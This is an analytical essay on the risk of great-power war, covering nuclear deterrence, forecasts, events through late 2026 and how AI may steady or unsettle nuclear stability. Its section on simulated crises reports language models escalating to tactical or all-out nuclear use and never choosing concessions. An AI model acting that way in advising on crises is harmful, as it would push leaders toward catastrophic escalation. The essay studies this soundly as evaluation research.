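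Deterrence would weaken if one side learned to find and destroy the other's submarines and mobile missiles, perhaps with the help of AI, or to shoot down the missiles that survived. Deterrence also gives little protection against accidents. Jervis warned that even secure second-strike forces on both sides might not be enough, because a government that finds its situation intolerable may risk war anyway. Echevarria (2018) argues in *How Sanguine Can We Be about Great-Power War?* that nuclear weapons are so terrible that a threat to use them, especially by a democracy, is hard to believe.

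### Attitudes, trade, norms and alliances

Mueller attributes the peace to people in developed countries turning against war. In 1988 he called major war so improbable as to be obsolescent, and in *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth* (2020) he credited aversion to war, not American power, for the decline of war between states. Western Europe is his strongest case. France and Germany fought three wars in 70 years and now share a currency. But aversion to war keeps the peace only if every great power shares it. Mueller himself thinks the Second World War would probably never have happened if Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States had been the only countries able to start it. In 2020 he judged fears about an assertive Russia exaggerated, and Russia invaded Ukraine two years later. The memory of world war is also fading, since a soldier who was 18 in 1945 would now be 99.

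Trade raises the cost of war, and the value of the world's exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that moving a pair of countries from the 10th to the 90th percentile of economic interdependence cuts their risk of a deadly dispute by 32%. If that also held for great-power war, it would lower a rate of 2% a year to about 1.4%, and raise the chance of 81 years without one from 19% to 33%. Trade could explain part of the long peace, but not most of it. Echevarria recalls that before 1914 the Polish financier Ivan Bloch and the British writer Norman Angell thought economic ties had made a major war irrational. They were right about the cost, but governments went to war anyway. Governments can also cut these ties with tariffs, sanctions and export controls.

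Norms against conquest are harder to measure. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 stood out because such annexations had become unusual. Echevarria objects that great powers get around the rules, for example by using irregular forces or proxies and staying below the threshold of open war. The norm would end if a conqueror kept what it took and other governments came to accept it, so the terms of any settlement in Ukraine matter well beyond Ukraine.

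American alliances may also have kept the peace by making it clear whom the United States would defend. Russia has invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which are outside NATO, but has not invaded a NATO member. This is some evidence that the guarantees deter Russia, though governments may also avoid offering guarantees they expect to have to honor. Echevarria notes that an alliance can provoke a rival as well as deter it. The guarantees work only if others believe them. After Trump met Putin in November 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026) reported new questions among American allies about how close the two leaders had become.

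These causes do not protect every pair of great powers equally. 80,000 Hours' *Great power war*, a profile by Stephen Clare, names the United States and China, the United States and Russia, and China and India as the most worrying pairs. None of these pairs are allies, and none consists of two established democracies with a history of peace between them, the kind of pair that has almost never gone to war. Trade matters for two of the pairs but little for the United States and Russia. Clare adds that China's faster growth makes a lasting bargain with the United States hard to reach, because terms that both accept today may look unfair to China later. Nuclear deterrence is the only one of the five causes that clearly applies to all three pairs, so peace between them depends on it more than a list of five causes suggests.

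### Rarer wars and deadlier wars

Deterrence works by making war terrible, so it may have made great-power war less likely but far deadlier if it happens. These effects change the total risk in opposite directions. The table compares two imaginary worlds, using invented figures.

| | Without nuclear weapons | With nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a great-power war begins | 2% | 0.4% |
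| Average deaths in such a war | 30 million | 300 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 600,000 | 1.2 million |
| Chance of 81 years without one | 19% | 72% |

In this example, nuclear weapons make war five times rarer and ten times deadlier, so expected deaths double. A long run without war is 3.7 times as likely in the nuclear world as in the non-nuclear one. Each further year without war should therefore make an observer slightly more confident of living in the nuclear world, where expected deaths are higher.

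We cannot tell whether the real world is like this by counting wars, because the second column gives the deaths in a war that has not happened. We have to estimate those deaths from the size of arsenals, the plans for using them and the likely effects on harvests. The world had about 64,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has around 10,000 now. If a few hundred warheads that would survive a first strike are enough to deter an attack, most of the others added to the possible death toll without making war less likely.

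History offers better evidence on how often nuclear rivals fight and how far their wars go. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described a "stability-instability paradox," in which each side may feel freer to use force on a smaller scale if both know that all-out war would be suicidal. In 1988 Jervis listed several wars that nuclear weapons had not prevented, including Vietnam's conquest of Cambodia, in which a Soviet ally attacked a Chinese one, and China's attack on Vietnam in return. Greg Cashman's *What Causes War?*, a survey of the research, reports broad agreement that war is much less likely when both sides have nuclear weapons, but that crises and smaller clashes still occur. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in 1999 and 2025, and both times stopped well short of nuclear use.

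This pattern supports half of the argument. Small conflicts continue under deterrence, and the two sides could lose control of any of them. But as with near misses, each one that stops in time is also some reassurance. Great-power wars were also becoming rarer and deadlier for centuries before 1945, so nuclear weapons would have continued an older trend.

### What has changed since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is nearing its fifth anniversary (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The Russian army tried again this fall to break through in the Donbas but had not succeeded by early December (Meduza, *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle*, 2026). On 4 December, after a meeting with American and Ukrainian officials, the European Commission said it was "fully prepared for peace talks with Russia" (Fenbert, *Officials from Europe,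 Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, 2026). The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, said that Putin has promised victory this winter and may have to consider diplomacy if it does not come (quoted in Culverwell, *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*, 2026).

The war in Ukraine counts against the view that trade or norms are enough to restrain a great power, since neither stopped Russia from invading. It counts somewhat in favor of deterrence, though five years is a short test. The United States and its allies have armed Ukraine for years without sending their armies to fight, and Russia has not gone to war with them over it.

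New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ran out, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), in *How America's "better" became the enemy of the good*, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits, Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and the two were not talking. At the end of September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

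On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated the 1985 statement by Reagan and Gorbachev that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. Renshaw and Hunnicutt reported that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and made no commitment to reduce their arsenals. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, December 2026) also covers the plan. A dialogue could reduce the chance of a misunderstanding, but it would not limit the number of warheads.

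China has long refused to join formal limits because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, a position also described in Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads at the start of 2025 and was adding about 100 a year, while the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000, including retired ones. On Waltz's reasoning, China's growth could make war less likely, because in a crisis an enemy might be tempted to attack a force small enough to destroy in one strike. The growth also makes treaties harder. If each of the three powers insisted on having as many warheads as the other two combined, no set of numbers could satisfy them all. But a country doesn't need that many warheads to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so the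 main danger of an unlimited buildup may be that it would make a war deadlier rather than more likely.

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026, and Croucher now describes it as a frozen conflict with rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz. It does not count as a great-power war because no great power has entered it on Iran's side. But the blockades put warships close to other countries' shipping, where a clash could start. The war may also persuade governments without nuclear weapons that they need them, and more nuclear states would mean more chances for an accident.

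### From causes to a number

Clare's forecasts combine the historical record with judgment. In 2022 he compared two hypotheses, a constant risk of 2% a year and a "durable peace" in which the risk fell by 80%, to 0.4%. Before considering the length of the peace, he gave the constant risk a probability of 65%. Accounting for the 77 years without a major war lowered that to 35%. Weighting each hypothesis by its new probability gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects this estimate.

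| Input changed | Chance of great-power war by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None (Clare's own figures) | 45% |
| Ignore the 77 quiet years | 61% |
| Constant risk starts at 80% instead of 65% | 55% |
| Constant risk starts at 40% | 35% |
| Durable peace cut the risk by 50% instead of 80% | 65% |
| Durable peace cut the risk by 95% | 29% |

Accounting for the quiet years lowers the forecast by 16 percentage points, but changing the size of the assumed reduction, which is almost entirely a matter of judgment, can move it by 36. The forecast is probably also too low, because its 2% rate is Braumoeller's rate for very large wars, while the question covers direct great-power war of any size.

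In the 2023 profile, Clare put the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. His earlier calculation implied 22%, and the other 11 points came from the rest of his evidence, including tensions between the powers and other people's forecasts. Five members of the forecasting group Samotsvety reviewed his 2022 estimate and put the chance of a war this century at 23.5%. Their considerations included the changed incentives of the nuclear era. Clare also drew on Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions. These forecasts are easier to compare when converted to yearly rates.

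| Forecast, made in 2022 or 2023 | Chance | Average rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety: great-power war by 2100 | 23.5% | 0.35% |
| Clare: great-power war by 2100 | 45% | 0.77% |
| Metaculus: world war with over 10 million deaths before 2050 | 20% | 0.82% |
| Clare: great-power war before 2050 | 33% | 1.5% |
| Metaculus: war between two of the ten biggest military spenders by 2048 | 50% | 2.7% |

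The highest rate is about eight times the lowest, partly because the definitions differ. The last question could count a war after 250 casualties if one side occupied the other's territory. Spending is also an odd test of great-power status, since Ukraine's wartime budget put it among the top ten in 2023. Forecasts for single pairs are not much lower than those for all great powers together. In June 2023, pooled forecasts gave a 17% chance of war between the United States and China before 2035 and a 19% chance of war between China and India. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one war would be 33%, the same as Clare's figure for all pairs combined over a period 15 years longer.

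Surveys of experts are scarcer. Clare found one, by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, which was slightly more pessimistic than Metaculus, but he advised against giving it much weight. Neither source shows how much its forecasts rely on the historical record.

All these forecasts predate the end of New START and the war on Iran. Someone could accept Clare's figures for the past and still think that the causes of the peace have weakened since. If the durable-peace rate is now 1% a year instead of 0.4%, his estimate of the chance of a great-power war over the next 77 years rises from 45% to 63%.

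## Whether AI will steady or unsettle relations between great powers

AI could strengthen some causes of the peace and weaken others. Daryl Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to their conventional forces and to nuclear command and control, the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. The same tools could show a government that its rival is not about to attack, or help it destroy the rival's missiles. There is too little experience to tell which effect is larger, so most of the debate is about how AI might produce each one.

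### Watching rivals and catching false alarms

A government that can see that its rival is not preparing an attack has less reason to arm, mobilize or strike first. Gaddis gave satellites some of the credit for the long peace, and software that compares thousands of images a day could give governments a fuller view than human analysts can. The same software could check whether a rival is keeping to a limit on warheads or launchers, but American and Russian strategic forces have had no such limits since New START expired.

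Better surveillance of mobile missiles helps both inspectors trying to count them under a treaty and attackers trying to destroy them. But an attacker needs to know where nearly all the launchers are at the same moment, while an inspector only needs to find most of them some of the time. Moderate improvements in surveillance should therefore help treaties well before they make a surprise attack feasible.

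Satellites are less useful for checking AI itself, because a data center looks the same from above whatever its computers are doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building guarantees into the hardware that runs AI. A government could then assure others that its AI program would not undermine their nuclear deterrents, even if the balance of power shifted. The hardware would have to resist tampering by the government that owned it, and rivals would have to believe that it was tamper-resistant.

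AI might also prevent misjudgments in a crisis. When Soviet satellites registered sunlight as missiles in 1983, Petrov had to rely on his own reasoning and the lack of confirmation from ground radars. Software could compare a warning with data from every other sensor within seconds. The danger is that people will trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, a tendency Kimball calls automation bias.

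Automation bias could cancel the benefit of using AI to screen out false alarms. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year and officers wrongly believe one in 100, or about one a century. If AI screens out nine in ten, only one gets through every ten years. But if officers come to trust the system so much that they believe one in five of those, they will believe a false alarm about once every 50 years, twice as often as before.

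### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence aimed at AI projects. They worry that a rival could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Every country would be in danger if the rival lost control of it, and a rival that kept control might be able to dominate everyone else. They conclude that no great power will accept a large disadvantage in AI, and that each will disable any project that threatens to create one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

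*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes ways a state could sabotage a rival's AI development, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centers or chip supply chains. For this mutual threat to be stable, each side must be able to see what the other is building and to sabotage it. The paper cites three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that governments will sabotage weapons programs they fear, but they are poor evidence of how a great power would respond to sabotage, because Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons and North Korea had at most a small arsenal.

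Sabotage can also fail. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that American and Israeli efforts, including open war, to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its program have not succeeded so far.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM may become unstable as defenses improve. If better surveillance rules out covert sabotage and AI projects can withstand cyberattacks, the only remaining threat is a missile strike. Steps that look defensive, such as protecting laboratories against spies and hackers, could therefore force a rival to choose between accepting defeat and bombing a great power's territory.

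MAIM also depends on a harder judgment than nuclear deterrence does. A country hit by a nuclear weapon retaliates after an unmistakable attack. Under MAIM, a government has to attack before the danger arrives, based on an estimate of what a rival's software will soon be able to do. If the estimate is wrong, the attack is unprovoked. The threat of sabotage might still make governments more cautious, but it would add a new kind of false alarm.

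### Finding hidden missiles

Nuclear deterrence requires that enough weapons survive an attack to retaliate, and AI might help an attacker find them. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined this possibility in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and an interview with 80,000 Hours. Their interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, writes that some theorists think sophisticated AI could locate and destroy all of an adversary's nuclear weapons. Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible, and that such a strike could start and end a great-power war within hours.

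*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike would be worth the risk. An attacker who cares only about the expected result would strike if the value of success exceeded

V = [I + (1 − π) × D] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, D is the harm the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I is what the attacker loses by acting. If π is small, the strike is worthwhile only if the attacker stands to gain a great deal.

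The table applies this to a country with 100 hidden launchers and leaves out I, which is small compared with D. It assumes that the attacker's chance of finding and destroying each launcher does not depend on what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Value of success needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 38,000 times the harm of retaliation |
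| 99% | 37% | 1.7 times |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 times |

An attacker who can destroy nine launchers in ten is still almost certain to suffer retaliation. Deterrence could therefore survive years of progress in detection with little visible change, then weaken quickly as the share an attacker can destroy approaches 100 percent. This reasoning treats all retaliation as equally bad, but one surviving launcher does less damage than a hundred, so the weakening would begin somewhat earlier.

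The chances of finding each launcher may also not be independent. If the launchers all hide in the same way, a method that finds one may find them all. If an attacker's new way to track submarines has a 30% chance of working against the whole fleet, adding submarines of the same kind does little to reduce that chance. This is a good reason for a country to keep nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

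An attacker cannot rehearse a first strike on a real enemy, so its decision to launch one would depend on what it believed π to be. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that the risks countries take with AI in the nuclear domain depend on both technological progress and their beliefs about it. An overconfident attacker might strike when its real chance of success was small. A government that overestimated its rival's AI might fire its own missiles in a crisis for fear of losing them. Either mistake could start a nuclear war even if AI never became able to find submarines.

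### Whether countermeasures will be enough

People who expect deterrence to survive point out that the defender can respond by moving its launchers more often, deploying decoys, jamming sensors or building more weapons. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026), a study of a very long-range Russian missile, notes that experts do not foresee an imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, despite recent damage to its forces and growing American missile defenses.

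Earlier warnings also give some reason for doubt. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* cites two leading nuclear scholars who warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later. Nobody has attempted a disarming strike since 2006. That is weak evidence that the scholars were wrong about the technology, since a government might be able to carry out such a strike but not want to. It does show, however, that a better chance of success is not enough by itself to start a war.

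The defender's main difficulty is time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly speeds up research, an attacker might find new methods faster than a defender could change its forces. Perry World House's partial answer is that militaries absorb new technology slowly. An attacker that needs new satellites, undersea sensors or missiles also faces long delays. The worst case would be software that could find the defender's launchers using sensors the attacker already had.

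Some countermeasures preserve deterrence but make an accident more likely. The Burevestnik study considers what might happen if Russia launched the missile early in a crisis to keep it safe. This could deter an attack, but the other side might mistake it for preparation to attack. A government worried about its launchers could also prepare to fire on warning alone, or let junior commanders launch if they lost contact with the capital. Either step is quicker than building a submarine, and either would have made the false alarm of 1983 more dangerous. So even if AI never makes a successful first strike possible, it could raise the risk of war.

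### Less time to decide and more reason to hurry

Kimball warns that AI-enabled warfare will shorten the time available for human judgment, and that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out more creative ones. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes how an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network, or launched a military cyber operation, could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

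The Cuban missile crisis shows why extra time to deliberate matters. Kennedy's advisers met for about 43 hours. Most of them at first favored air strikes and an invasion, which would probably have been the most dangerous option.

AI could also give leaders more time to think after a short warning by doing in seconds the analysis that once took staff officers hours. But if both sides fight faster, each has to act sooner to keep up, and the extra time may disappear. Leaders with a secure second-strike capability would feel this pressure less.

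Governments may have a reason to give up some human control on purpose. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which nuclear threats backed by automated systems may have been more credible because they left less to human choice. Automation would solve the problem Echevarria raised, that nuclear threats are hard to believe, but it would also remove people like Petrov from the process.

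AI could also shift the balance of power so fast that a declining state would rather fight now than later. The study of hardware guarantees describes a feedback loop in which a lead in AI helps a country build better AI and other technology, until its rivals cannot catch up. Suppose two powers dispute something worth 100 units to each, and each would lose 15 units in a war. One has a 50% chance of winning today but expects AI to cut this to 30% in five years. Fighting now is worth 50 minus 15, or 35 units, while waiting would probably bring a settlement worth about 30, so it does better by fighting. If its chances would fall only to 40%, it does better by waiting. A declining state has a reason to fight now when it expects to lose more from its decline than from a war.

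Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive than almost any prize could justify, so a shift in power should not tempt a state to attack a rival that can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) lacks this protection. In its model, the first side to build AGI dominates every domain, the loser cannot retaliate, and neither side reduces the chance of catastrophe by waiting alone. But this conclusion assumes that AGI brings total dominance. A country that lost the race could still retaliate with nuclear weapons unless the winner could destroy or intercept them, so the danger from a sudden shift in power would again depend largely on whether those weapons survived.

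### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI systems themselves behave in crises, mostly using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the early work. In wargames among invented nations, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

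Payne ran a longer and more elaborate simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides chose a public statement of intent and a private action, without seeing the other's choice. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

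Counting both sides of its game against itself, each model had 14 chances to play a leader.

| Share of 14 appearances in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

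GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini reached it once, by deliberate choice. Nuclear threats seldom worked, with opponents de-escalating after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concessions or surrender.

Like a short peace, Claude's record of no all-out war in 14 appearances is weak evidence that the risk is low. A true rate of up to 19% per appearance would produce such a record at least one time in 20. Fourteen games therefore cannot establish the firm limit on Claude's behavior that Payne describes.

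GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the setting. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in open-ended games and in all eight of its appearances in games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The result still suggests that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another.

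Real leaders have behaved very differently from these models. In at least 16 of the 21 games, at least one side used nuclear weapons. If real crises had led to nuclear use that often, the chance of getting through ten of them without it would be less than one in a million. The record since 1945 is too short to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk, but it easily rules out the possibility that leaders behave like these models. Some of the difference comes from the game, which put the players in severe crises and always produced a winner, whereas real governments can accept an inconclusive outcome.

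Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger test with a simpler task. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios, and the team gave versions of them to eight models, asking each question five times and collecting about 380,000 answers in all. Seventy-six of the scenarios involved escalation and offered a choice between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

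Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on escalation and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. A model's five answers to the same question all matched only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. The researchers note that some of this difference may reflect real differences in strategy.

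Tactical nuclear use was common in Payne's games and almost absent in the single-question test, partly because each game involves many decisions. A 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn becomes a 28% chance over 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. This is still far below his results, so the setting must matter as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in the single-question test, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical weapons in most of Payne's games.

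Neither study can estimate the risk of war between real governments. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison and tested the models on English multiple-choice questions, without the documents and instructions that a ministry would add. The results are more useful for deciding which AI tools a government should trust. A model that recommends a nuclear threat one day and restraint the next, given the same facts, is a poor basis for a decision. A ministry could test its own system this way before a crisis, repeating each question many times.

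### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called it the first time the two countries had said so (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some version of this commitment.

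Official talks then stalled. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments held their last formal dialogue on AI in May 2024, and that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing two years later to begin a new one. CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that at their September 2026 summit in Washington, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

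In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of that summit. According to the Chinese text, AI must stay under human control. According to the American text, the two governments would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. Lonergan notes that neither the dialogue nor the incident channel has any means of enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals easier to understand and reduce the chance of accidental escalation.

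After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had reached a broader agreement that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first point covers far more than the second, and Bessent did not say what makes an action major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

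The powers have not agreed on what human control means in practice. Kimball says there are no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account, and the Irregular Warfare Center says the same of the United States, China and Russia. The 2024 commitment to human control rules out a machine that launches by itself, a scenario that Perry World House describes as relatively easy for governments to disavow. It does not cover the warnings, targets and options that reach a president before the decision, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had misread a radar signal would still satisfy it.

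A shared commitment could still be a starting point for more precise ones. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading to nuclear escalation, along with regular reports and independent audits of AI in nuclear operations. Perry World House adds that slow military adoption of AI helps negotiators, because an agreement reached now would govern systems that will keep changing for years.

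### Applying the record to a new technology

Deterrence has held for 81 years, but this does not show that it will continue to hold despite AI. Concluding that it will assumes that the causes of the long peace will stay the same, and the dispute is about whether AI will change them.

The first argument has some support from earlier technological shocks. Hydrogen bombs, intercontinental missiles, missile submarines, missiles with several warheads and precise guidance all changed the nuclear balance without starting a great-power war. But five cases are a small sample. Laplace's rule gives a one in seven chance that the next such change leads to war, and even if each change had a 45% chance of leading to war, all five would pass without one about one time in 20.

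The second argument, that AI is so new that the record is worthless, goes too far because important causes carry over. Leaders with AI advisers still know that a nuclear war could destroy their countries, and most of today's alliances predate language models. Taken literally, the argument means going back to 1945, when there was no record and Laplace's rule gave a 50% chance of war in the first year. Hardly anyone believes the risk is now that high. A better approach is to use the record to estimate the risk without AI, then consider how much AI might change it.

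If the risk of great-power war is 1% a year without AI, close to Laplace's estimate for the next year, and AI is equally likely to halve it to 0.5% or double it to 2%, the chance of war over the next 25 years is 26%, compared with 22% if AI had no effect.

Ten years without a great-power war would barely help to show whether AI had halved the risk of one or doubled it. The chance of ten such years is 95% if AI has halved the risk and 82% if it has doubled it, so they would favor the halved risk by only 1.16 to 1. Someone who began with even odds would end up 54% sure that AI had made war less likely. It would take about 200 years without a great-power war to reach 20 to 1, and AI will have changed many times by then.

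A war would be stronger evidence, but it would come too late to be useful, and it would still be hard to tell whether AI had caused it.

Years without great-power war are stronger evidence against predictions of a large increase in risk than against predictions of a small one. If AI raised the risk to 10% a year, the chance of ten years without war would be 35%, compared with 90% at a risk of 1% a year. About 31 years without war would favor the lower risk by 20 to 1. So a claim that AI makes war likely within a decade can be tested fairly soon, but a claim that it doubles a small risk cannot.

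### Evidence that arrives sooner

More frequent events provide evidence faster. The table shows how long it would take, on average, to get 20 to 1 evidence about whether AI has halved or doubled the rate of three kinds of event. The present rates are illustrative. The calculations include evidence from events that happen as well as from quiet periods, so the times for war differ from the 200 years of unbroken peace.

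| Event | Assumed present rate | Time needed if AI doubles it | Time needed if AI halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | One a century | 235 years | 371 years |
| Serious crisis between great powers | One every eight years | 19 years | 30 years |
| False alarm or dangerous military encounter | Four a year | 7 months | 11 months |

Incident reports are therefore the fastest source of evidence, and the new channel between Washington and Beijing could supply them if both governments use it. But more reports would not necessarily mean more incidents, because a new channel also leads people to report events they would once have kept quiet. To compare incident rates fairly over time, both sides would need to record incidents by the same rules for several years, or search their old records for the same kinds of event.

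Fewer crises would also not prove that the risk of war had fallen, because that risk depends on both how often crises occur and how often they escalate. One crisis every eight years with an 8% chance of war gives a risk of 1% a year. If AI halved the number of crises by improving surveillance but tripled the chance of escalation by giving leaders less time to decide, the risk would rise to 1.5%. Investigators should therefore record how each incident unfolded, including how many minutes leaders had to decide, whether anyone checked the AI system's output against an independent source, and how many people could still have stopped an attack.

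Governments can partly measure warning times in advance because they know how fast missiles fly and how long their own procedures take. Exercises can show whether officers use the minutes AI saves them to check a warning or to act sooner, and can safely test whether officers accept a planted false alarm.

It is harder for outsiders to judge whether nuclear forces would survive an attack, but a navy can test this by trying to track its own submarines with the newest tools. The results would be secret, and a government that learned its submarines were easy to find would have strong reason to hide it. Outsiders could more easily see its response, which might be to build more launchers, keep more of them moving, or put its forces on higher alert. China's growing arsenal fits this pattern, though it also fits a wish for equal status with the United States and Russia. A shift to launching on warning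 would be more alarming than a larger arsenal, because it would show that a government no longer trusted its forces to survive an attack.
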